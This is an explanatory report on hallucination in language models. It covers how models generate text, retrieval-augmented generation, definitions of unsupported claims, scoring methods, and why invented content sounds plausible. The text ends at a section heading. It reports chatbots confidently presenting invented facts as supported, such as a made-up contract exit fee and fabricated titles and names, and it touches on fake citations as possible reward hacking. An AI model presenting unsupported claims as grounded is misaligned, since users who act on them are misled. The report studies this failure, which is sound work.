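# Plausible but unsupported answers from language models, and why they are hard to detect

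## Language models, sources and answers

A large language model is a computer program that produces text. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on these models, and people use them to answer questions about documents, such as what a lease allows, how much profit an annual report shows, or which court decisions bear on a dispute. The document is then the source, the information the model should answer from. Often every statement in the answer follows from the source, but sometimes one or two do not. These are written in the same even tone as the rest, so readers can hardly spot them without checking the document. Researchers and journalists often call such a statement a hallucination, a word they also use for other kinds of error.

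To see how supported and unsupported statements can end up side by side in one paragraph, it helps to know how the program writes.

### One token at a time

In the technical sense, a language model is a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) illustrates this with the phrase "So long and thanks for". The model gives each possible next word a probability, which in this example is 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". The software draws one word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the phrase and runs the model again on the longer text. If it draws "all", the probability that "the" comes next is 0.77, so the chance that the phrase continues with "all the" is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34.

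A whole answer works the same way. If c is the text that the model starts from and x₁ to xₙ are the words of the answer, then

p(x₁, …, xₙ | c) = p(x₁ | c) × p(x₂ | c, x₁) × … × p(xₙ | c, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each word depends on the starting text and on every word the model has already produced, so an early error becomes part of the input for everything after it.

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most common English words are a single token. Words in other languages are split into more tokens. The German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy, for example, has 12 words and takes 27 tokens.

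Suppose a user types "Who wrote The Origin of Species?" into a chat window. The software assembles the prompt, which is all the text the model receives, and splits it into tokens. It replaces each token with a list of numbers and passes these lists through a neural network, a large arrangement of simple computing units. The network outputs a probability for every possible next token, and "Charles" should rank high. The software picks the most probable token or, depending on a setting called temperature, a somewhat less probable one. It appends this token to the text and repeats the process until the model generates a special token that marks the end of the response.

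Jurafsky and Martin explain that a model generating text one token at a time can answer questions because its training text contains many questions followed by answers, which makes a good answer a probable continuation of a question. Developers strengthen this tendency by training the model further on large sets of instructions and suitable responses. Current models also generate reasoning before they answer, and many can call a search engine or a calculator along the way. They generate the reasoning and the calls token by token, just as they generate the answer.

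A language model's basic generation loop has no step that compares a finished sentence with a document. Developers can add an external check, and the model's reasoning may well include a passage that reviews the source, but that passage is also generated text and can be wrong.

### What the model learned and what it has in front of it

A fact can reach an answer by two routes, and the difference matters for everything that follows.

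One source of the information in a language model's answers is its training. A neural network contains parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them. In the main phase of training, called pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in an enormous body of text, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make the right token more probable. Predicting well requires a lot of information. A model would struggle to complete "'A Room of One's Own' was written by" unless its parameters connected the book with Virginia Woolf. The information that a model can state from its parameters without consulting a document, such as where the Louvre is, is called its parametric knowledge.

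A language model's parametric knowledge ends at a cutoff date. OpenAI's model page *GPT-6 Astra* lists that model's cutoff as 30 April 2026. Parametric knowledge also leaves out anything that was never in the training text, presumably including most companies' contracts and everyone's medical records. An answer drawn from the parameters comes with no source to check it against.

A model can also draw on information in the prompt. A user can paste in a contract and ask a question about it. The company that runs the chatbot normally adds a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the user does not see; Claude's is thousands of tokens long. The prompt does not change the model's parameters, and as Jurafsky and Martin point out, whatever the model picked up from it is lost when the conversation ends. Researchers call answering from parameters alone "closed-book" and answering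 with documents to hand "open-book", terms borrowed from school examinations.

The context window limits how much text fits into the prompt. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* defines it as all the text a model can refer to while generating a response, including the response itself, and likens it to working memory. Anthropic's help page *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists one million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI gives 1,050,000 for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, so a million tokens is about 2,500 pages, many times the length of almost any single contract.

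A model may use a document poorly even if the document fits in its context window. Anthropic warns in the same documentation that accuracy and recall decline as the number of tokens grows, an effect it calls "context rot", and advises developers to choose carefully what they include.

A language model still uses what it learned in training when the prompt includes a source, such as a contract. It computes the probability of each next token by running the prompt through its parameters, so both the prompt and the training influence every word of the answer. The finished text doesn't show whether a given phrase is based more on that contract or on the thousands of others in the training data.

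### Searching first: retrieval-augmented generation

A law firm or an insurer has far more than 2,500 pages, and nobody wants to pay for a model to process all of them at every question. The usual solution is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Jurafsky and Martin set out its basic form in three steps:

1. A search program, the retriever, takes the question and returns the passages from a document collection that it ranks as most relevant.
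2. The software builds a prompt from these passages, an instruction such as "Based on these texts, answer this question", and the question.
3. The language model generates an answer from that prompt.

In their example, the question is what year *The Magic Flute* premiered. The retriever finds passages about the opera, and the model answers 1791 and cites the page. The only change to the formula above is that c now contains the retrieved passages as well as the question.

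In the first step, "relevant" means only that a passage resembles the question. Traditional retrievers compare the words of the question with those of each passage and give more weight to rare words. In a toy collection of four tiny documents, the query "sweet love" gets a score of 0.747 against "Sweet sweet nurse! Love?" but only 0.078 against "Sweet sorrow", which lacks the word "love". Newer retrievers compare numerical representations of meaning, so a passage can match without sharing any words with the question. With either method, a passage can score highly without answering the question. If a user asks what it costs to end a contract early, the retriever will probably return the termination clause, whether or not that clause mentions a cost.

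Unlike closed-book answering, RAG can draw on private and recent documents, and it can point to the passage it used, which gives the user a way to catch a mistake. Some refined versions reorder the passages after the search, and others let the model decide when to search and in which collection. In the basic version, the model has had no special training in using the passages, so developers must, as Jurafsky and Martin put it, "hope that it will correctly figure out which passages are useful".

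### An example: leaving a contract in month 8

The following case is invented, and simple enough to check by eye.

A company buys a service under a 24-month contract at 4,000 euros a month. Either side may leave on 60 days' notice after month 12. The contract has no clause on early exit fees. A manager gives the contract to a language model and asks, "What happens if we leave in month 8?" The answer contains four claims that a reader can check one by one.

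| Claim in the answer | What the contract contains | Status |
|---|---|---|
| (a) The term is 24 months. | A term of 24 months | Supported |
| (b) Notice is possible only after month 12. | A right to leave on 60 days' notice after month 12 | Supported |
| (c) Leaving earlier costs the four months left until month 12, which is 16,000 euros. | A monthly price, but no rule on early exit | Unsupported |
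| (d) This is standard in the industry. | Nothing about other contracts | Unsupported |

The arithmetic in claim (c) is correct, since four months at 4,000 euros come to 16,000 euros. The monthly price and the twelfth month come from the contract, and the eighth month comes from the question. But the contract contains no rule that a customer who leaves early owes the months up to month 12. Other rules would be equally consistent with the text. The customer might owe all 16 remaining months, which come to 64,000 euros. Or the customer might owe the months up to the earliest permitted exit, which is roughly month 14 with 60 days' notice after month 12, for a total of 24,000 euros. The parties agreed on none of these rules, so a manager who budgets 16,000 euros is relying on a number that has no basis in the contract.

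The problem with (d) is different because the claim is about the world outside the document. It may be true, but nobody could learn it from one contract between two companies.

The model could have given a fully supported answer by stating (a) and (b) and adding that the contract has no provision on the cost of leaving before month 12. Someone who wants a figure would find that answer less satisfying.

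### How "hallucination" changed its meaning

According to *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022), the word "hallucination" was first used in computer vision to describe useful techniques, such as sharpening a low-resolution image by filling in detail that the original did not contain.

Machine translation researchers gave the word "hallucination" its unfavourable sense. Neural translation systems occasionally produced sentences unrelated to the text they were translating. Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018), in *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, used the word only for output "completely untethered from the source material", which excluded bad translations that still had some connection to the source.

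Research on automatic summaries then used a broader definition of hallucination. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) counted a summary as hallucinated if any part of it lacked support in the document. Annotators compared BBC news articles with one-sentence summaries and found unsupported material in more than 70 percent of the summaries. The systems were primitive by present standards, so the figure is only of historical interest, but the way of counting is still instructive. One article about a race for mayor of London did not mention the year, but a system's summary and a journalist's summary both added "2016". The year was correct, but it counted as a hallucination in both. Maynez and colleagues were willing to accept correct background knowledge that improved a summary, but over 90 percent of the material that the systems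 added from outside the article was wrong.

By 2022, the common definition of hallucination was, in Ji and colleagues' words, generated content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". They distinguished faithfulness, which is agreement with the source, from factuality, which is agreement with the world. But their survey shows that this distinction was already becoming less clear in research on question answering, where there was often no document and world knowledge in general was treated as the "source".

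After ChatGPT was released in November 2022, millions of people asked a chatbot questions without giving it anything to read, and newspapers adopted the existing term "hallucination" for its false answers. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) traces a similar shift in the research literature, where the word first meant output not grounded in a source and came to mean output that is untrue. The wider sense is now the textbook one. Jurafsky and Martin define a hallucination as "a response that is not faithful to the facts of the world".

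The same sentence can be a hallucination in one sense but not the other. Liu and colleagues imagine a model whose prompt includes a passage in which Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, the model answers that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might call that answer a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, but one who works on general question answering might well not, because the answer is true.

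For questions about a contract or an audit file, the older, source-based sense of "hallucination" is the useful one. From here on, the word means an unsupported claim that the model presents as if it were supported. Claim (c) is a hallucination because the contract gives no basis for the 16,000 euros and the answer presents the sum as if it did. Claim (d) is also a hallucination, even if every supplier in the industry turns out to charge exactly that.

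## What it means for an answer to be unsupported

The answer about leaving the contract in month 8 was easy to judge because the contract was short and the table had separated the answer into four claims. A real answer is a few paragraphs of prose, and whoever judges it has to decide where one claim ends and the next begins, which documents count as the source, and how much a reader may add from general knowledge. Two careful people who make these choices differently can disagree about whether a sentence is supported, even if neither misreads it.

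### Claims, source and entailment

Checking whether an answer is supported starts with splitting it into claims. *FActScore* (2023) introduces a method for scoring long answers that splits them into "atomic facts", which are units smaller than a sentence. *OpenFActScore* (2025), which builds on that method, defines atomic facts as short statements that each contain a single piece of information. The sentence "Notice takes 60 days and is possible only after month 12" contains two. If the notice period in the contract were really 90 days, a judge could only label the whole sentence "partly supported". Splitting it gives one supported claim and one unsupported claim.

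A claim also has to make sense by itself. In an example from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021), a user asks about George Harrison's first solo album and then asks how old he was when it came out. The system answers, "he was 25 years old". Nobody can check that sentence alone, because "he" could be anyone. The judge first has to expand it to "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' came out". In the study, annotators decided whether they understood an answer before they saw the source, because people who can see the source tend to fill in what an unclear answer leaves out.

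Some sentences, such as "Enjoy your fruit!", are neither supported nor unsupported, because they need no support. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of whether models stick to a document, with other language models as judges. One of the instructions to the judges exempts greetings, questions, opinions and disclaimers from needing support.

Next, the judge decides what counts as the source and what background knowledge to allow. The source might include the annexes to the contract, or the emails that preceded it. Nearly everyone would let the judge assume that a year has twelve months, but not that suppliers usually charge for early exit. The same instruction by Jacovi and colleagues forbids world knowledge "unless it is truly trivial".

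The last step is to check whether the source entails each claim, meaning that anyone who accepts the source and the permitted background knowledge must also accept the claim. A good test is to look for a counterexample, a case where everything in the source is true and the claim is still false. The contract could be exactly as written and the company could still owe nothing for leaving in month 8, so the contract does not entail claim (c), the 16,000 euros.

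Rashkin and colleagues offer a more everyday test: put "According to the source" in front of the claim and ask whether a typical reader would agree. "According to the contract, the term is 24 months" passes, but "According to the contract, leaving in month 8 costs 16,000 euros" does not. Their formal definition requires agreement "with a chosen level of confidence", so it has an adjustable threshold, which strict logical entailment lacks. This is realistic, but it means two studies can use the same test with different degrees of strictness.

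A source can fail to support a claim either by contradicting it or by having no information on it. Jacovi and colleagues give their judges an example in which the source reads, "Apples are red fruits. Bananas are yellow fruits." This source contradicts "Bananas are green" and has no information on "Bananas are cheaper than apples". They call only the claim about prices "unsupported". In this report, the word covers both claims, because the source entails neither.

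### Scoring claims and scoring answers

Once each claim has a verdict, the obvious score is the share of claims that the source supports:

claim-level score = number of supported claims ÷ number of all claims

*FActScore* uses this formula and averages the result over all prompts the model responds to. The contract answer has two supported claims out of four, so it scores 0.5.

According to *OpenFActScore*, the formula rests on three assumptions: nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, all claims matter equally, and the pieces of information in the source neither conflict nor overlap. The second assumption is the most troublesome in business, because the claim that the term is 24 months counts as much as the claim that the company owes 16,000 euros. A model could also raise its score by padding its answer. Four more correct statements about the price and the notice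 period would raise the score from 0.5 (2 out of 4) to 0.75 (6 out of 8), but the invented fee would still be there. The formula also ignores what an answer leaves out, as *FActScore* acknowledges, so a model that makes a few safe statements can outscore a more useful one.

Jacovi and colleagues use a stricter rule, under which an answer passes only if every claim that needs support has it. Rashkin and colleagues follow the same rule. The contract answer fails by this standard, as it should if a manager is going to act on it. But the rule treats an answer with one unsupported claim in fifty like an answer that is unsupported throughout, and it rewards saying very little. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a request to summarise the main reasons for a fall in revenue, to which a model responds that the company "faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue". The report supports this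 response, but the response is useless because it doesn't say what the challenges were. They therefore disqualify an answer if all three of their judge models find that it does not properly address the request.

The two scores can make the same system look very different. Suppose that each claim has a probability p of being supported, independently of the others. An answer with n claims then passes the answer-level rule with probability pⁿ, which is about 0.67 when p is 0.98 and n is 20. If the model presents every claim as supported, its hallucination rate is 2 percent per claim and about 33 percent per answer. In practice, errors probably cluster in the harder answers, which would lower the per-answer rate somewhat, but the gap is large enough that a hallucination rate means little unless the reader knows whether it counts claims or answers.

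A single study may use both pass-or-fail and graded scores. In one test in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026), an answer fails if human annotators marked any passage in it as unsupported. Another test combines the share of claims that are supported with the number of supported claims, measured against a quota of 32, so that a very short answer cannot score well.

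### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations

Researchers have also sorted unsupported claims into types. The oldest pair of labels is the most confusing because its meaning has changed at least twice.

In their study of news summaries, Maynez and colleagues classified hallucinations as "intrinsic" or "extrinsic" according to where the material came from. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents terms or facts from the document, while an extrinsic one adds material from outside it. In one article about the London mayoral race, Sadiq Khan is a likely candidate and Boris Johnson is the mayor. One system's summary began "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan", which is intrinsic because the article mentions both the man and the office. Another system changed Zac Goldsmith's first name to Nigel, which is extrinsic because that name doesn't appear in the article.

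Ji and colleagues kept the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" but defined them by how a claim relates to the source. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, while an extrinsic one is neither confirmed nor contradicted by it. In their example, the source gives 2019 as the year the US regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine. Changing the year to 2021 in a summary is an intrinsic hallucination. Adding a sentence about Chinese trials of a COVID-19 vaccine is an extrinsic one, because the article never mentions China. These definitions often agree with those of Maynez and colleagues, but they classify the Khan error differently. Maynez and colleagues called it intrinsic, but it would be extrinsic under the definition of Ji and colleagues because the article neither confirms nor rules out that Khan was once mayor.

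*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) made the biggest change by adding the model's training data as a second standard of comparison, because chatbots often answer without any document. It defines an intrinsic hallucination as one inconsistent with the input, and an extrinsic hallucination as one inconsistent with the training data. Agnimo and colleagues adopt these definitions and state that a claim counts as intrinsic even if the supplied text merely fails to support it. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) broadens "extrinsic" further to cover inconsistency with "training data or reality".

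Applied to the contract answer, the definitions give these results:

| Definition | (c) Leaving costs 16,000 euros | (d) This is standard in the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Maynez and colleagues | Intrinsic: misuses figures from the contract | Extrinsic: comes from outside |
| Ji and colleagues | Extrinsic: the contract neither confirms nor contradicts it | Extrinsic, for the same reason |
| Agnimo and colleagues | Intrinsic: the supplied text does not support it | Intrinsic, and also extrinsic if the training data do not support it |

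All three count both claims as hallucinations, even though they define "intrinsic" differently. But the meaning of a statement such as "this method catches most intrinsic hallucinations" depends on whose definition it uses, so readers need to find that out. A user who has only the contract and the answer also cannot apply the test against training data, because AI companies rarely publish those data.

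### Faithfulness, factuality and the search for one definition

*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) divides hallucinations differently. A factuality hallucination conflicts with real-world facts or has no basis in them, such as the claim that Thomas Edison developed the first practical telephone, or that building the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger", an animal that never existed. A faithfulness hallucination departs from what the user supplied, such as a summary that puts the origin of the Nile in the mountains when the retrieved passage puts it in the Great Lakes region of central Africa. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) adopts this division, and *HAD* (2025) expands on it.

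Huang and colleagues use "faithfulness" to cover more than agreement with the source, the usual contrast to agreement with the world. In one of their examples, a user asks a model to translate "What is the capital of France?" into Spanish, and the model answers "The capital of France is Paris" instead. In another, a model correctly reduces an equation to 2x = 8 but then concludes that x is 3. The first is a failure to follow instructions, and the second is a failure of reasoning. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) similarly defines faithfulness hallucinations in terms of departures from the user's instructions. A "faithfulness" score may therefore count both invented facts and answers in the wrong language.

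Some researchers use "factuality" to mean what most others call faithfulness. Jacovi and colleagues, for example, describe their test, in which a model must rely on one document alone, as a test of "factuality with respect to given context". *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) keeps this wording and averages the document test with three others, including one that measures what models know without any document.

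Bang and colleagues object to this division and want to reserve "hallucination" for inconsistency with what the model had access to, treating truth as a separate problem. Suppose someone asks a model in late 2024 where the latest Summer Olympics were held, and the model, whose training data end in September 2023, answers Tokyo. The answer is out of date, since Paris hosted the Games that summer, but it matches the training data. Bang and colleagues therefore count it as a failure of factuality, not a hallucination. The distinction makes practical sense because newer information fixes the Tokyo answer, whereas a model that invents things needs to be trained to abstain.

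Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025) argue in *The Map of Misbelief* that the split between faithfulness and factuality makes every true answer count as faithful, even one that contradicts the supplied text. This misreads at least Huang and colleagues, whose category for conflicts with that text has no exception for true statements.

Liu and colleagues try to combine all these definitions into one. Anyone measuring hallucination has to specify a reference world, which determines what counts as true; a view, which is the part of that world the model has access to; and a conflict policy, which determines which information takes precedence when two pieces conflict. Every claim is then true, false or unknown, and an answer counts as a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false. The reference world for a summary is the article, while for a general question it is the real world, even if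 the model has access to none of it.

The scheme is a useful checklist because it makes people write down choices that they otherwise leave implicit. But it treats unknown claims differently from the definition used here. In one of its examples, the retrieved document describes Freedonia as a fictional country with no capital. The model's answer gives the capital as Freedstadt and the population as two million. Liu and colleagues mark the capital as false and the population as unknown, and only the false claim makes the answer a hallucination. Under the definition used here, the population is a hallucination too, since the document gives no basis for it. The difference matters for the 16,000 euros. If the contract is the reference world and neither confirms nor excludes a fee, claim (c) is merely unknown. It becomes false only if someone adds the rule that any fee not in the contract does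 not exist. For work with documents, it seems safer to count unknown claims as unsupported, because the manager who budgets for an invented fee is no better off if the contract doesn't contradict it.

### Supported is not the same as true

An answer can be supported by its source but false, or unsupported but true. Hajji and colleagues imagine a source that gives 2001 as the year Google was founded, when the correct year is 1998. If we add a correct sentence to that source, so that it reads "Google was founded in 2001. Its headquarters are in Mountain View, California", it can illustrate all four combinations of supported or unsupported with true or false.

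| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the source | "Google's headquarters are in California." | "Google was founded in 2001." |
| Unsupported by the source | "Google was founded in 1998." | "Google was founded in 1989." |

A judge can decide whether a claim is supported by reading the source. Deciding whether the claim is true requires evidence about the world, which may be difficult or impossible to get. This difference is a large part of the appeal of measuring support.

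Few people would defend the claim in the bottom right cell. People disagree about whether the claim next to it, which is true but unsupported, is an error.

Maynez and colleagues argue for tolerating some unsupported material, because people who summarise a text draw on what they already know, and a sports report benefits from its author's understanding of the game. In their data, annotators found unsupported material in 76.9 percent of the summaries written by BBC journalists, compared with 73.1 percent for the best system. The comparison is a little unfair to the journalists, who wrote these sentences as introductions to their articles and had no reason to repeat every detail further down. Still, a rule against all unsupported material would reject about three quarters of these professionally written summaries, so it plainly doesn't measure what readers care about. Ji and colleagues add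 that tolerance depends on the task. It is very low for summaries and for reports generated from data, and higher in open-ended conversation, where the system should also be engaging.

Some definitions of support are strict. Jacovi and colleagues do not let a model use outside knowledge, even when that knowledge conflicts with the document. In one test that Agnimo and colleagues use, a correct statement counts as a hallucination if the supplied text does not support it. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* applies a similar standard to training data. It counts a correct statement as a hallucination if no training example supports it, because the model reached it through a failure of reasoning. On this view, a lucky correct answer is no reason to trust the model's next one.

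A more practical argument for strictness is that a reader cannot use the source to tell a true addition from a false one, since neither appears there. Ji and colleagues report that most of the literature treats such additions with caution for this reason. In a contract or an audit file, what is generally true may also be irrelevant. Most suppliers may charge for early exit, but the manager asked whether this one does.

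Much of the dispute goes away if the answer marks what it adds. Suppose the model had written, "The contract has no rule on early exit. From general knowledge, and not from this contract, suppliers often ask for some payment." The second sentence is still unsupported, but it is not a hallucination in the sense used here, because the answer does not present it as part of the contract. The reader gets the extra information and knows to check it separately. Where the task forbids outside knowledge, as in the test by Jacovi and colleagues, even a marked addition breaks the rules. For unmarked additions in document work, the strict side has the better case, because the reader can't tell the true ones from the false ones and will rely on both.

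### Hard cases

A definition that works on apples and bananas may still give trouble with ordinary prose.

Inference is the most common difficulty. A supported claim does not have to repeat the words of the source, and Maynez and colleagues do not count anything a reader can infer from the document as a hallucination. *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* (2021) describes a summary that correctly mentions three fugitives. The mention is supported even though the number three appears nowhere in the article. In an example from Rashkin and colleagues, the source gives running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three films, and the answer gives the total for the "Lord of the Rings" trilogy as 558 minutes. That answer is also supported if the judge may assume that these three films make up the trilogy and that all the figures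 are for the cinema versions.

In an example from Huang and colleagues, a news item describes a paper on quantum computing by a Dr. Kim, and the summary refers to "Dr. Kim from South Korea". The name makes that a reasonable guess, but Dr. Kim could come from Chicago even if everything in the item were true. The nationality therefore fails the counterexample test, whereas the running time passes once the assumptions about the films are in place.

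Changes of certainty are easier to overlook because they can be small. Suppose a source reads "The merger may close in June" and the answer reads "The merger will close in June". They differ by one word, but the answer is unsupported because the source can be true even if the merger never closes. Liu and colleagues insist that "X is true" and "X is likely true" are different claims, so whoever splits an answer into claims must keep any "may" attached. The reverse change is harder to judge, because "may close" arguably follows from "will close" but gives the reader a false impression of doubt. Rashkin and colleagues told their annotators to fail any output that was misleadingly worded, left out important context or changed even slight details. That standard is stricter than entailment and would probably catch the weakened version.

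It is not always clear what counts as common knowledge. Hardly anyone would object if a summary of an article about Paris added that the city is the capital of France. Fewer people know which films make up a particular trilogy, and Rashkin and colleagues note that such background knowledge varies from person to person. They asked five annotators about each example and used the majority verdict, which doesn't show how close the vote was. The problem is worse in specialist work. An auditor knows that a "qualified opinion" means the auditor has reservations about the accounts, but a layperson might take it for praise. It is sensible to decide in advance whose common knowledge counts, and to be stricter when a wrong assumption would have serious consequences.

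Sometimes an answer combines two passages that do not belong together, as in "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan" and, in a way, the fee in claim (c). A reader who searches the source for "Khan" and "London mayor" will find both and may well not notice that the error is in how the answer connects them. This is a reason not to split claims too finely, because a judge that checks the person and the office separately will miss the false link between them.

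Sources can also be wrong. Bang and colleagues describe a document that puts the 2024 Summer Olympics in the wrong place. The user asks where the Games took place according to the document, and the model answers Paris. That is true, but it is unsupported and doesn't answer the question about the document. If the user had simply asked where the Games took place, the best answer would be to report the location given in the document and add, clearly marked, that other records give Paris. Rashkin and colleagues acknowledge that a claim that faithfully repeats a false document passes their test, so they recommend judging the quality of the source separately.

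The claim-level score assumes that the information in the source does not conflict, but sources sometimes disagree. Say a contract sets a notice period of 60 days and an amendment sets 90. Each answer passes the "According to" test if the judge reads only the document that states it. For conflicts within the training data, Bang and colleagues accept a claim if any part of the data supports it. Hajji and colleagues, by contrast, test models on passages that contradict themselves and treat every question about those passages as unanswerable. Neither rule suits the contract, because lawyers would normally let the later amendment prevail. If the people who set the task adopt that rule as their conflict policy, in Liu and colleagues' sense, "90 days" is supported and "60 days" is not. If they choose no policy, the model can still give a supported answer by reporting that the contract has 60 days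 and the amendment has 90.

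## What plausibility is and why unsupported content has it

A claim is plausible when it fits what the reader expects, whether or not anything supports it. A manager who read that leaving a contract in month 8 costs 16 million euros would look for the mistake. A figure of 16,000 euros is about what the manager expects, so it may go straight into the budget, even though the contract supports neither figure. Unsupported claims from language models are usually plausible because of how developers train and test the models.

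### Plausible to whom?

Plausibility is how likely a claim seems to a particular reader before anyone checks it. A lawyer who drafts service contracts might immediately doubt the 16,000-euro fee. A customer who can give 60 days' notice only after month 12 has to pay until about month 14 anyway, so the lawyer would find an invented fee of 24,000 euros more plausible.

Research papers tend to define plausibility without reference to a reader. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) quotes the Merriam-Webster dictionary, which defines a hallucination in AI as "a plausible but false or misleading response" without mentioning who finds it plausible. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses "plausible" in its mathematics for any text that isn't nonsense. That is a much lower standard, and even the figure of 16 million euros would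 meet it.

Plausibility is easy to confuse with fluency, expressed confidence, internal coherence and truth because they often occur together. But an answer to the manager's question can have any one of these qualities without being plausible, or be plausible while lacking that quality.

| Property | Has it, but is implausible | Lacks it, but is plausible |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | "Leaving in month 8 costs 16 million euros." | "For leave in month 8 is to pay 16,000 euros." |
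| Expressed confidence | "The fee is definitely seven cents." | "The fee may be 16,000 euros, but this is uncertain." |
| Internal coherence | "The price is 4 million euros a month, so four months cost 16 million." | "Notice is possible only after month 12. The company can give notice in month 8." (Each sentence is plausible by itself.) |
| Truth | A correct report of a clause that sets the exit fee at one cent | "Leaving in month 8 costs 16,000 euros", if the supplier has no right to the money |

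Real answers mix these properties. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports how three chatbots answered in November 2025 when asked what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT said the meaning depends on context, then gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". DeepSeek began with "Of course!" and gave "Perfect Guard Group Buy". Claude gave "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", which it described as trading on the New York Stock Exchange. All three answers are fluent and wrong, and only ChatGPT's is hedged. Claude's is also incoherent, because a privately held fund does not trade on an exchange, and the name's initials don't spell PGGB. A reader in a hurry could miss both problems because the answer looks like an entry in a list of abbreviations.

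### Lies, confabulation and bullshit

Several writers dislike the word "hallucination" and have proposed others. Each alternative brings along a theory of what goes wrong.

A person lies by stating something they believe to be false in order to deceive. A little evidence supports applying the word to language models. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) refers to experiments in which larger models could estimate fairly well whether their own answers were right, so a model may generate a claim that it would rate as doubtful if asked. But a doubtful rating is much weaker than a belief that the claim is false, and it doesn't establish any aim to deceive. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, studies invented references at length and explicitly makes no claim that the models deceive strategically.

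Confabulation is a medical term for what some patients with damaged memories do when they fill a gap with an invented recollection and believe it themselves. The comparison with language models fits in that both fill gaps without bad intent, but researchers on language models often use the word more narrowly. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* applies it to answers that a model gives without sufficient knowledge and that are arbitrary or contradict each other when someone repeats the question. For example, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, which is in autumn, and it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The exit fee of 16,000 euros might well come out the same every time, because the information behind it is in the contract and the question, and the narrower definition would then not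 cover it.

In his essay *On Bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave "bullshit" a technical meaning that separates it from lying. A liar misrepresents the facts or their own beliefs about them, whereas a bullshitter misrepresents what they are up to, and may even say something true (passage reproduced in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*). Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, apply this idea to language models. They call speech "soft" bullshit if it only disregards the truth, and "hard" bullshit if the speaker also tries to deceive the audience about what the speaker is doing. In their view, ChatGPT's output clearly meets at least one of these definitions. Pretraining gives this view some support, since it rewards a model for predicting text whether or not the text is true.

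Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, agrees that models can bullshit, in the sense of answering factual questions without first assessing whether the content is true, but argues that they need not if developers add suitable guardrails. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* objects to applying a moral category meant for human speakers to a system that isn't an agent. Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, worries that the label may distract university teachers from practical ways of reducing harm.

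The label has a more basic drawback for work with documents, because it doesn't separate correct details from invented ones. If everything a model generates is bullshit, that includes both the correct 24-month term and the invented fee, and the manager still doesn't know which to rely on.

"Hallucination" is also an imperfect word because it suggests that the model perceives something, but as defined here it at least requires no view about beliefs or intentions. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) uses a similar definition. It distinguishes text based on evidence in the prompt from text based only on learned patterns. It accepts that a model needs both, and describes the failure as presenting text based only on learned patterns as if it were based on evidence in the prompt.

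### Filling a gap with what usually stands there

Unsupported claims are plausible largely because pretraining teaches a model what text is likely. Even if the model lacks a particular fact, its parameters still hold much information about what kind of text belongs where that fact would go.

Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, which is *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning* (Carnegie Mellon University, 2001). ChatGPT gave "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" (Carnegie Mellon, 2002), DeepSeek gave "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning" (Harvard, 2005), and Llama gave "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games" (MIT, 2007). All three answers are wrong, but each has a title in roughly the right field, a leading university and a year within six of the correct one.

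The exit fee could arise in the same way. Texts about leaving a contract early often mention a cost, so after the words "Leaving earlier costs", an amount of money is far more probable than a statement that the contract has no rule about leaving early. Multiplying the monthly price by the number of months left until month 12 gives an amount that looks like many other exit fees.

Readers form their expectations from much the same kind of text that models are trained on. A manager who has seen exit fees in other contracts expects one here, and the training data presumably contain thousands of similar contracts. Text that is probable for the model therefore tends to seem probable to the reader. A human typing error, by contrast, has no connection with what readers expect. It may easily turn 16,000 into 160,000, which someone is likely to notice. Errors in likely text mostly fit readers' expectations,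 so readers have little reason to check them.

### When training knowledge leaks into the answer

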